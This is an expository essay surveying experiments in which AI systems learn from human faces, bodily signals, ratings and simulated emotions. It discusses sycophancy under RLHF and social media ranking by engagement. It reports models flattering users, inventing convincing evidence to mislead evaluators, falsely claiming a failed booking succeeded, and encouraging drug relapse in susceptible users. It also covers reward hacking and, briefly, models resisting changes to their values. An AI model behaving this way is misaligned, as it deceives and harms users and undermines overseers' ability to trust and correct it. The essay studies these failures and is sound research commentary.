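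A more direct test of caring would change only the model's representation of the other person's distress and leave her words the same. If the model then did worse on its assigned task in order to help her, even when she could never learn of the help or rate it, it would seem to give her welfare some weight. Researchers would still have to check that the model wasn't just continuing a familiar story about a kind assistant.

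### Attempts to build caring in

Some researchers have tried to change how a model represents other people. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) describes a method that gives the model pairs of similar prompts, one about itself and one about somebody else, and trains it to reduce the difference between the resulting activations. The researchers trained five versions of each of three language models and tested each version on 250 examples of a scenario that invites deception. The trained models deceived much less often.

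The hope is that a model trained to treat "you" much like "me" will be no readier to deceive you than to deceive itself. Meffert's experiment measured a rough human counterpart, the overlap between feeling a touch and seeing someone else feel it. Telling the offenders to empathise increased that overlap, but there was no evidence that it made them kinder. A model might also deceive less after this training because it has become worse at deception. To deceive someone, it has to keep track of what she doesn't know, which may be harder if the training has blurred the line between her knowledge and its own. Such a model might also repeat the mistake of the robot that learned a woman wanted coffee and then wanted coffee for itself. Evidence of caring would require the model to remain good at telling its user's beliefs and wishes from its own, and to help her when her wishes differ from its own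 and helping means giving up something it wants.

Anthropic takes another approach. It trains Claude using a constitution, a long document describing the character and values the company wants the model to have, including concern for users' long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate requests. Some of Claude's behaviour fits that aim. Sofroniew and colleagues gave two versions of the model a message from a user who had cut off most people because only the AI really listened. The version trained only to predict text wrote that it was honoured by the user's trust before raising a concern. The version trained as an assistant bluntly called the isolation a warning sign. This comparison can't separate the effect of the constitution from that of the rest of the training, and a model that had only learned to write like a caring friend would give the same answer. Claude's behaviour during long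 tasks would be more informative, especially where nobody had mentioned anyone's welfare and nobody would have noticed if Claude neglected it.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed in August 2025 that developers should give AI systems "maternal instincts". He argued that a mother and her baby are the only example he knows of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one, but admitted that he did not know how to build such instincts. Hibbard had also compared his machine to a mother, but rewarded it for signs of happiness. A mother wants her crying baby to stop, but she would be far more alarmed by a baby too ill to cry. Experimenters could give a machine a similar choice between silencing a distress signal and treating its cause, which would be harder. A machine that cared would treat the cause even if the signal had already stopped, though one that recognised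 the experiment might do the same to pass it.

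## Experiments with agents taught by faces, voices and bodily signals

A machine meant to treat the cause of a baby's cry must first learn something from the cry. Researchers have tested this kind of learning for almost twenty years, mostly with simulated agents in games and mazes. They started with signals that people give on purpose.

### From buttons to faces

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) described TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A human trainer watches an agent and approves or disapproves of what it does, for instance by pressing one of two buttons or saying "yes" or "no". The agent gets no other reward. It learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which estimates how strongly the trainer would approve of action a in situation s, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

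People need a moment to react, so a press could refer to any of several recent moves. Suppose data on reaction times suggest a 20 per cent chance that it refers to the latest move, a 50 per cent chance for the one before, and a 30 per cent chance for the one before that. A press worth 1 point then gives the three moves 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 points. If no press comes, the agent learns nothing, since the trainer may have stopped watching.

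A TAMER agent pursues only immediate approval. Knox and Stone chose this design because an attentive trainer already accounts for an action's later effects when judging it. Like the near-term rewards that Byrnes considered, this design also gives the agent little reason to manipulate its trainer. The agent could still learn moves that only look good, like the grasping agent that hovered in front of the camera.

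Knox and Stone reported that people without technical training could teach agents two tasks, and that these agents needed less practice than agents learning alone. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play a bowling video game, and every agent matched or beat its trainer's average score. The trainers could recognise a good throw without being able to make one, which counts against Silver and Sutton's worry that human ratings hold agents back. Good actions are easier to recognise in bowling, where everyone sees the pins fall, than in medicine.

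In *Affect and Learning*, Broekens (2007) trained a simulated robot using facial expressions instead of button presses. A person watched the robot learning a task, and software converted the person's expressions into rewards and punishments in real time. The robot learned significantly faster than one without an observer. But it also received an ordinary reward for the task, so the expressions helped it towards a goal the programmer had already specified. Broekens concluded only that emotion helps learning in some cases.

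### Mario at the science museum

People training a TAMER agent press the feedback buttons often at first and then much less, but their faces keep moving. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) therefore asked in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* whether facial expressions could replace the button presses. At a science museum in Amsterdam, they filmed the faces of 561 visitors aged 6 to 72, who each spent up to 15 minutes training an agent to play a version of Super Mario Bros. The researchers excluded 63 people, most of whom had misunderstood the instructions, pressed keys at random or interrupted their relatives, leaving 498.

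The researchers told some participants that the agent would learn from their faces as well as their key presses, but it learned only from the presses. Some participants also saw a leaderboard showing how the agents of their friends or relatives were doing. Afterwards the researchers trained a neural network on two-second clips of people's faces, each centred on a key press, to predict whether the person had pressed "good" or "bad". They had about 207,000 presses and always tested the network on people whose clips it had not been trained on.

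| What participants were told | Accuracy without a leaderboard | Accuracy with a leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Only key presses count | 66% | 73% |
| Faces count too | 70% | 78% |

Predictions from people's faces beat random guessing, which was right about half the time, so the faces carried some information about approval. Accuracy was highest when people had been encouraged to perform or compete. It was lowest for people given neither encouragement, whose expressions are probably closest to what an assistant would see in an ordinary kitchen.

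Li and colleagues then replayed the recorded training sessions with the network's predictions in place of the key presses. In three of the four groups, the resulting agents did only a little better than agents trained on random feedback. In the group with both the leaderboard and the instruction about faces, the agents scored around 10. Li and colleagues call this close to the result for agents trained on the true "good" and "bad" presses, but it is only about half their score of around 20.

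All the agents' scores rose quickly and then fell. The researchers noticed that trainers first taught Mario to run to the right, which finishes the level and earns 100 points, but later taught harder things such as picking up mushrooms, which earned nothing. Some of the decline may therefore have come from agents doing what their trainers wanted, which the score no longer measured.

The replay also made the problem easier than it would be in a home. The key presses determined when the network processed a face, and at those moments the person was certainly judging Mario. A system without buttons would have to infer whether a smile was about the game. The faces came from sessions with the original agents, so no one was reacting to the new agents' mistakes.

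### Watching a taxi lose money

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang, Knox, Stone and colleagues (2020) recorded people's reactions instead of having them press buttons. Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched a simulated taxi drive around a small grid. The taxi earned $6 for each passenger, lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and lost $5 for hitting a parked car, and the participants' pay depended on its earnings. The researchers told participants only that they were recording reactions for research, and didn't ask them to teach the taxi. To provoke reactions, they programmed the taxi to switch at random between heading for passengers, roadblocks and parked cars.

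Because the researchers paid the students, they could reasonably assume that the students wanted the taxi to make money. Armstrong and Mindermann say every observer needs an assumption of this kind. It told the researchers which reward to attach to each stretch of video. A neural network then learned to estimate, from face and head movements, the probabilities that the taxi had just received +6, −1 or −5. The network got no information about the taxi itself, so the researchers could try it on other machines.

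The researchers tested whether the network could rank the three objects by value from a person's reactions. They scored each ranking with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. With three objects, a perfect ranking scores 1, a ranking with two adjacent objects swapped scores 1/3, and guessing averages 0. Six of the researchers first tried the task themselves, watching the faces beside a version of the game that disguised the objects. They averaged 0.21, and only one, who scored 0.57, did significantly better than chance. The network also did significantly better than chance on recordings kept out of its training, though it had trained on other recordings of the same people.

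In a live test with ten new people, the taxi used their reactions to decide what to pursue. It started by treating all six ways of assigning the three rewards to the three objects as equally likely, updated these probabilities after each event, and drove according to the most likely one. Suppose it hits a parked car, and the network estimates from the observer's frown a 60 per cent chance that the reward is −5, a 30 per cent chance of −1 and a 10 per cent chance of +6. Then it picks up a passenger, and the estimates from a nod are 70 per cent for +6, 20 per cent for −1 and 10 per cent for −5. Multiplying the two probabilities that fit each assignment, then rescaling the results to total 100 per cent, raises the probability of the correct assignment from 17 per cent to 52 per cent. The next most likely assignment, at 26 per cent, also gives passengers +6 but swaps the two penalties.

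This taxi is a small value learner that uses the network to infer preferences from faces. It earned more than a random driver would in nine of the ten sessions, but it became confident of an assignment that put passengers first in only three. Because of the pandemic, the researchers had to run these sessions informally, at home with unpaid friends, which may have weakened the reactions.

They also tested the network on 14 of the original participants as they watched a robot arm sort drinks cans from other objects. When they pooled everyone's reactions, the network's ranking of eight robot movements agreed fairly well with the true ranking (τ = 0.70). What the network had learned from reactions to the taxi therefore carried over to the robot arm, though again with people whose faces it had been trained on.

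Cui and colleagues had less success when they trained networks to tell from people's reactions whether the taxi had just chosen the best available move, or how much worse its choice was than the best one. None of these networks did better than always guessing the average. The researchers suspect this is because two consecutive moments can look almost identical on video but need different labels. Their system could recognise a crash from someone's face, but not the wrong turn that led to it. Silver and Sutton's plan for correcting an agent through human distress would require detecting the mistake before the crash.

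### A racing pulse and an error in the brain

When people are frightened, blood moves away from their fingers, and a fingertip sensor detects a smaller pulse. This reaction sometimes starts before anything has gone wrong. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) recorded four people driving a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes each. In one recording, the driver's pulse shrank before the car hit a wall.

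They trained a neural network to predict the size of the pulse from the view through the windscreen, on a scale from 0 for the most alarmed to 1 for the calmest. A learning car then received the reward

r̂ = λr + (1 − λ)r̃,

where r is the reward for the task, such as speed, r̃ is the predicted pulse, and λ sets the balance between them.

Much depends on λ, as an invented example shows. Suppose driving fast beside a wall scores 1 for speed and 0.2 for calm, driving at half speed in the open scores 0.5 and 0.8, and standing still scores 0 and 0.9.

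| λ | Fast beside a wall | Half speed in the open | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

McDuff and Kapoor found the same pattern. With a λ of about 0.25, the car learned faster and became cautious about collisions sooner than one rewarded only for the task. When the pulse signal dominated the reward, the car stayed safe by hardly moving. To check whether the network was just measuring the distance to the wall, they also trained a car with a reward based on its exact distance. That car did worse, perhaps because the drivers' pulses also reflected dangers such as turning too fast.

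No driver was present while the car learned, so its reward was a prediction of a driver's fear based on a picture. The drivers had also been reacting to threats to themselves. The maze had walls and ramps but no pedestrians, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a reward would make a car careful of people outside it.

Most of the newer work, from 2025, uses brain signals. When people see a mistake, electrodes on the scalp pick up a characteristic signal called an error-related potential. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) considers this signal attractive as feedback because people produce it automatically, without interrupting what they are doing. That paper and *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) both criticize earlier systems because they mostly used the signal as a simple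 alarm and many had to be recalibrated for every user.

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) reports a test with decoders for 12 people, using brain recordings from a dataset. Adding the decoded signals to an infrequent task reward sped up the agent's learning for nearly all of them. This held even for people whose signals the software decoded only moderately well, which suggests that quite noisy feedback can still be useful alongside a correct task reward.

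An involuntary signal is harder to fake than a button press, but it reflects only the mistakes a person notices. Someone watching a robot prepare the wrong dose of a drug will produce no error signal if the dose looks right to them. With a button, they could at least look up the dose before answering.

### What a smile means

Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, used viewers' facial expressions to improve a program that draws simple sketches. Webcams recorded 28 people's reactions to 334 drawings, and a neural network learned which kinds of drawing were associated with amusement and contentment and which with sadness and concentration. A second network adjusted the program's drawings towards the first kind. The adjusted drawings produced significantly more amusement and less sadness in new viewers. In a separate test, people preferred the adjusted drawings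 2,843 times and the originals 1,770 times.

The new rhinoceroses looked more like rhinoceroses, and the new cats had bigger, smiling faces. The program, unlike the machine in Yudkowsky's smiley-face scenario, drew smiling faces because they made real people smile. A smiling face is harmless on a cartoon cat and was probably what the viewers liked.

Jaques and colleagues suggest that an AI motivated by people's expressed satisfaction "will be less likely to take actions against human interest", much as Hibbard did in 2001. Their experiment doesn't test this, because the program could only move lines on a screen. It does show that smiles are only loosely connected to satisfaction. In a pilot study with seven people, smiling correlated with higher ratings of the drawings (r = 0.55 for amusement). But people also smiled at the idea of an AI that draws and at their own faces on the webcam, and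 one person smiled broadly at a scribble. Faces also became sadder on average as people looked at more drawings, so the same expression could mean different things at the start and end of a session.

In the taxi experiment, smiles made up a large share of the reactions but were not strongly associated with either good or bad events. Frowns and nods were more informative. Cui and colleagues point out that several earlier systems had counted every smile as approval. Such a system would have rewarded the taxi for some of its crashes. A value learner that modeled smiles as equally common after good and bad events would have learned nothing from them. Other researchers have found that people often smile when they are frustrated.

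Cui and colleagues cite research that found expressions also vary with the person, the culture and the situation. Their participants had an average age of 20, and they warn that a network trained on one group may misread another group's expressions. Li and colleagues' museum visitors came from more than 27 countries, but the researchers say cultural differences may have affected their results.

Fitting a system to one person avoids some of these problems. In a 2016 study that Sutton co-wrote, an agent used a single user's face to learn which grip to select. Li and colleagues report that the agent adapted quickly when the user's preferences changed and needed fewer explicit corrections. However, the user had practised and knew that their face was controlling the agent.

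### When the machine can work on the face

In most of these experiments, an agent could affect people's reactions only by doing its task well or badly. The taxi could pick up a passenger but couldn't try to amuse the observer, and the car had no driver it could sedate. Reward tampering was therefore impossible, so the good results are no evidence that a more capable agent would refrain from it.

Social robots are different because they direct their actions at the person whose reactions they measure. Li and colleagues mention robots that adjust their humour using the audience's laughter and smiles. This suits a comedian, whose job is mostly to make people laugh, but a teacher judged on laughter would have a reason to make students laugh instead of teaching them.

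In *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills* (2016), Goren Gordon and colleagues built a robot that played a language game with children. Software estimated how positive and how engaged each child was from the child's face, and combined the two estimates into the robot's reward. Over two months with 34 children in preschool classrooms, the robot learned to vary its encouragement from child to child.

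The robot was meant to help children learn, but its reward measured their mood and attention. Suppose a silly dance scores 9 points for delight and teaches no words, while a vocabulary game scores 6 and teaches four. A robot that can choose either will pick the dance because it earns more reward. Gordon's robot could choose only among ways of motivating a child within the game, so its designers had already ruled out most of the choices that would please a child without teaching Spanish.

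## Experiments with language models trained on approval and emotion

Training a language model on people's approval can teach it far more than Gordon's robot tutor could learn. The tutor had only a few ways of encouraging a child, while a language model can write almost anything, including flattery and lies. Developers commonly train chat assistants on approval with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers first showed to work on simulated robots and video games.

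### From comparing clips to comparing answers

Some tasks are easy to judge but hard to define or demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught such tasks with three processes that run at the same time:

1. An agent acts in a simulation, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
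2. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices by the Bradley–Terry rule. Its scores are the predicted reward that the agent learns to increase.

The reward model lets the person judge less than 1 per cent of what the agent does. The robot learned its backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. On eight standard robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In one game the agent never got past the first level, but in a driving game it beat an agent trained on the real score, because people gave credit for any progress towards passing another car.

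OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), also describes the grasping agent mentioned earlier, a simulated robot hand that hovered in front of the camera. The trick worked because the evaluators saw only a flat picture. Because the researchers noticed it, they could fix this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

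Collecting new comparisons throughout training also prevented some unwanted behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, one agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. This supports Silver and Sutton's claim that people can correct a reward step by step, at least for an agent that can't anticipate the correction.

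Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model learns to imitate examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

A slight preference among the raters can become a strong habit in the model. Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and raters prefer an answer that agrees with her to one that corrects her 55 per cent of the time. By the Bradley–Terry rule, the agreeing answer scores ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.2 points, more. Training doesn't aim to reproduce the raters' 55 per cent. It aims for a high score, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and the best possible result is

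π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y) / λ),

where π₀(y) is the probability of answer y before this training, r(y) is its score and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the model originally agreed with the user 10 per cent of the time, it will agree 45 per cent of the time with λ = 0.1 and 86 per cent of the time with λ = 0.05.

Researchers also study a simpler procedure called best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and the one that the reward model scores highest is used. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats N as a measure of how strongly the procedure optimises for the score. If 10 per cent of answers agree with a user's mistake, and they all score slightly higher than the answers that correct it, the best of 32 will agree with the mistake 97 per cent of the time.

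### How much sycophancy comes from the raters

Sycophancy means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. They also gave up correct answers when the user wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. In one exchange, the assistant correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, then apologised and switched to India.

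Sharma and colleagues asked AI assistants to analyze famous poems, in user messages that credited the poems to the wrong poets. The assistants frequently repeated the user's mistake, even though the test included only poems whose authors each assistant could name.

To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from data that Anthropic had collected for training. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user, and then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Being more truthful also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability of choosing an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, so the raters' bias was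 closer to the 55 per cent in the Great Wall example than to always preferring flattery.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. On 266 common misconceptions, it scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it favoured the agreeing answer 45 per cent of the time. This was a severe test, because the researchers had selected each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts.

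Optimising for such scores had mixed effects. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to flatter users about their writing and repeat their mistakes. But it was already sycophantic before this stage, and best-of-N sampling with the same reward model made another version of Claude less sycophantic on two of the measures. Raters' preferences therefore explain only part of the sycophancy.

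In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 open models from five families at successive stages of training. The tendency to abandon an answer when the user objects was largely absent from models trained only to predict text, but present in every model with further training. When the user's objection named an alternative answer, most of these models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The further training includes supervised fine-tuning as well as training on preferences, so a model may learn to give way partly by imitating polite example conversations.

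A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), attributes greater sycophancy in larger models to their skill at inferring what a user believes. But suggesting a wrong answer swayed GPT-4 the least of the five assistants in Sharma's study, so more capable models aren't always more sycophantic. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) note in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that researchers have measured sycophancy in several ways without testing how people perceive it. Some users may think an assistant is just being polite when it changes its answer, even though the new answer is wrong.

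### Wrong answers that look right

Users can often spot flattery, but it is much harder for them to notice that a model has become better at making its mistakes look correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this second problem in two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs.

The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For the programming task, they rewarded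 the model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests of each problem, which roughly matched how the students checked programs.

| Reward used in training | Rise in how often people approved of the output | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
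| Two simplest program tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. The reading model had learned to invent more convincing evidence, including statistics, and to defend a wrong answer consistently instead of contradicting itself. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the tests the students thought of. The students were still making an effort, spending an average of 558 seconds on each program from the trained model and 540 on each from the original.

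In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct. The models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. The original rewards scored convincing mistakes as highly as correct outputs, and training made convincing mistakes more common. This can happen without any intention to deceive, but it is still hard to detect. A method that uses a model's internal activations had almost perfectly detected a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the models trained with the original rewards.

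These were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. More time would probably have helped the evaluators, but more capable models attempt harder problems, for which ten minutes or even a day may not be enough.

### Manipulating the few users who reward it

Users reveal much more about themselves to a model than paid evaluators do, which gives a model trained on users' ratings a chance to adapt its behavior to each of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the process.

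In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them, which it learned to do within a few rounds of training.

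Most real users of a therapy service would presumably not reward such replies, so the researchers reduced the proportion of simulated users who did to 2 per cent. The model learned to identify these users from their backgrounds and encourage them, while giving everyone else sound advice.

A calculation shows why training favours this. Suppose a thumbs up scores 1 point and a thumbs down scores −1. Sound advice for everyone pleases 98 users in 100 and averages 0.96 points. Encouraging everyone to do harm averages −0.96. Giving sound advice to the 98 and encouragement to the other two averages 1.00, so the model scores highest by treating the two groups differently. That is only 0.04 points more than sound advice for everyone, but the model still learned to do it in training.

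The experimenters had included hints in the susceptible users' backgrounds that these users were gullible or dependent on the therapist, but the effect persisted with other cues. The same kind of training also significantly increased problematic behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the problem. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the tests showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

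The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward harm, but it can't show how many real users would. The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward it, and they concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. Wen's evaluators were real people, but they had less at stake. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, discussed in the next section, came closer to a test on real users.

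### A simulated user's mood as the reward

A thumbs up expresses a judgement, but a person can feel worse after a conversation she rates highly. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a project at the Chinese technology company Tencent, instead trained a model on a simulated user's feelings. It comes closer than the other studies here to Hibbard's proposal to reward machines for human happiness, although the training involved no human users.

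Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 situations such as academic stress and quarrels with friends. They instructed it to improve its friend's mood or become closer to that friend. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, played a user with a personality, a problem, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, DeepSeek-V3 reasoned about how that user would feel and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100. The reward was the final score divided by 100.

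The best version, which had to write out its thoughts before each reply, raised its average score on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2. The share of conversations that ended with the user scoring below 10 fell from 76 to 9 per cent. The model's score in ordinary small talk also rose, from 37.8 to 62.1, while its score in mathematics fell only from 77.8 to 76.6.

The model's replies moved from −4.50 to +4.08 on a scale from −5 (offering solutions) to +5 (offering empathy). It praised users more and tried more often to identify the feelings behind their words. Advice remained rare, but it now raised the user's mood instead of lowering it, which suggests that the model had learned when advice was welcome.

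Wang and colleagues argue that the model didn't game the reward, because higher scores didn't come simply from longer replies and the simulator calculates each emotion score by explicit steps of reasoning. Earlier research had also found that the simulator's scores agreed well with established psychological measures of empathy. These are reasons to take the improvement seriously, but they don't rule out gaming, since a model can flatter someone in a short reply and a reproducible score can still be wrong.

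The main weakness is that DeepSeek-V3 also played the user in the tests. The trained model may have learned what comforts people in general, or only what raises DeepSeek-V3's estimate of their mood. The trained model's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6 when the simulated user was more reserved and demanding. That user would be harder for anyone to comfort, so the drop doesn't prove that the model learned only to raise DeepSeek-V3's estimates. Conversations with people, who could report how they felt the next day, would be better evidence.

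Even with a perfectly accurate emotion score, a reward based on the user's mood when the conversation ends can favour less helpful responses. Suppose a man is anxious about a tax letter he hasn't opened. Ten kind messages may lift his mood to 90. Persuading him to open the letter may save him from a fine but leave his mood at 60 that evening, so it would earn a lower reward.

Other systems trained on emotion have exploited their rewards more obviously. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model that earned reward by naming the emotions a person showed. Extra words carried no penalty and improved its chance of including a correct one, so it produced long lists of emotions until the researchers penalised length. *Echo-N1* (2025) reports "severe reward hacking" when a reward model scored empathetic replies on a continuous scale. Training was more stable with a yes-or-no reward that took account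 of a reference answer.

### Asking after the consequences are known

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies for manipulation. First, they mixed in examples of safe behaviour, which made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting but made the model look better on standard tests. Second, they had another language model discard harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which the filter was worse at recognising.

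A different remedy is to change when people give feedback. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and that the adviser can influence that prediction. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate the advice.

Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three in the shop has it. Liang and colleagues score a suitable purchase at up to 1 point, depending on price, no purchase at 0 and an unsuitable one at −1. If the chatbot falsely claims that the cheapest set is 8K and she is 95 per cent sure that the claim is true, she expects 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90 points. If it tells her the truth, she buys nothing and expects 0. Immediate feedback therefore rewards the lie. If she instead gives feedback after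 seeing the picture at home, the lie scores −1 and the truth still scores 0.

The researchers compared immediate and hindsight feedback using small Llama models as shopping assistants and a larger Llama model to play the customer and simulate outcomes. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily during training while the real value of customers' purchases fell below zero. With hindsight feedback, both rose, and the real value ended above zero. Liang and colleagues found similar patterns for restaurant recommendations and course advice. In an online study, real people also made better choices and were more satisfied with the assistant trained on hindsight feedback.

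The simulator doesn't have to be perfect. It may wrongly predict that a television will break, but the chatbot can't change that prediction by describing the television more attractively, because the conversation isn't part of the simulator's input. Silver and Sutton wanted people to give feedback after experiencing an outcome, such as eating a cake. This method approximates that feedback without requiring anyone to buy the television.

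Hindsight helps only if the consequences appear in the simulation and the evaluator can recognise them. A shopper soon notices a poor picture, but a patient may not learn for ten years that reassuring advice delayed a diagnosis. Hindsight also doesn't protect people when advice changes what they want. In the earlier example of the news app, a reader who has come to like outrage will look back on a year of it with satisfaction.

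### Whether training changed the objective

A model that pleases people more after training may have adopted a new style, become more skilled at pleasing them, or started pursuing approval as a goal. Most of the improvement in Wang's model could come from style, since the main change was that it sounded warmer. Wen's models became more skilled at persuading evaluators but barely improved at the tasks themselves.

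Williams's experiment gives the best reason to suspect that training changed the model's objective. The model gave each user whichever kind of advice that user rewarded, sound or harmful, as an agent pursuing thumbs up would. But a simple habit of encouraging people who sound dependent would produce the same pattern. The harmful behaviour spread to related settings and often to quite different ones, and Liang's shopping assistants became less truthful on general questions after training on immediate feedback. Both results are evidence against a very narrow habit, but a general tendency to say agreeable things could still explain them.

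The models' own explanations don't settle the matter, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. It hadn't written any reasoning during training, so the ratings had apparently affected its justifications as well as its replies.

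Measuring a model's internal activations may help distinguish kinds of sycophancy. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed kinds across 948 situations involving social pressure. A program that read only the replies identified the kind 57.8 per cent of the time, but the model's activations separated all three perfectly from the 14th layer onwards. Replies that look alike can therefore come from different internal processes, although some of the separation may reflect differences between the situations. A model could show any of the three kinds without seeking approval.

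Further feedback can probably correct a model's bad manner, but an agent that pursues a bad objective has a reason to protect that objective from change. Researchers have observed some models resisting changes to their trained values.

An experiment could test whether a model trained on approval has a flattering manner or pursues approval by giving it a new kind of user, one who approves only of blunt criticism. A model with a flattering manner would keep flattering her, while one that pursued approval would start to criticise her work, even good work if that earned a better rating.

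## What happened when deployed products learned from users' reactions

An experimenter can invent a user who approves only of blunt criticism, but a company has to learn from its actual customers. Several companies have trained products on what millions of people click, like and rate, and a few have published the results. Social media companies have been training on these reactions the longest.

### Ranking posts by predicted engagement

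Most social media feeds use an algorithm that scores each available post by predicting how the user will respond to it, then puts the highest-scoring posts first. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that X, as Twitter is now called, gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

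Suppose a woman has a 10 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.2 per cent chance of replying to it. She has a 2 per cent chance of liking a post insulting the party she votes for and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it. If a like counts for 1 point and a reply for 27, the photo scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.002 = 0.15 and the insult scores 0.02 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.29. The insult ranks above the photo in her feed, although her reply would probably be a complaint.

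Milli and colleagues tested whether this kind of ranking shows people what they say they want. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants read both sets in shuffled order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it. Someone who follows angry people will find angry tweets in both sets, so the comparison separates the algorithm's effect from the person's choice of whom to follow.

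The table gives some of the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the tweets in the chronological set varied among themselves.

| Measure | Algorithm's choices compared with the chronological set |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
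| How much readers wanted such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
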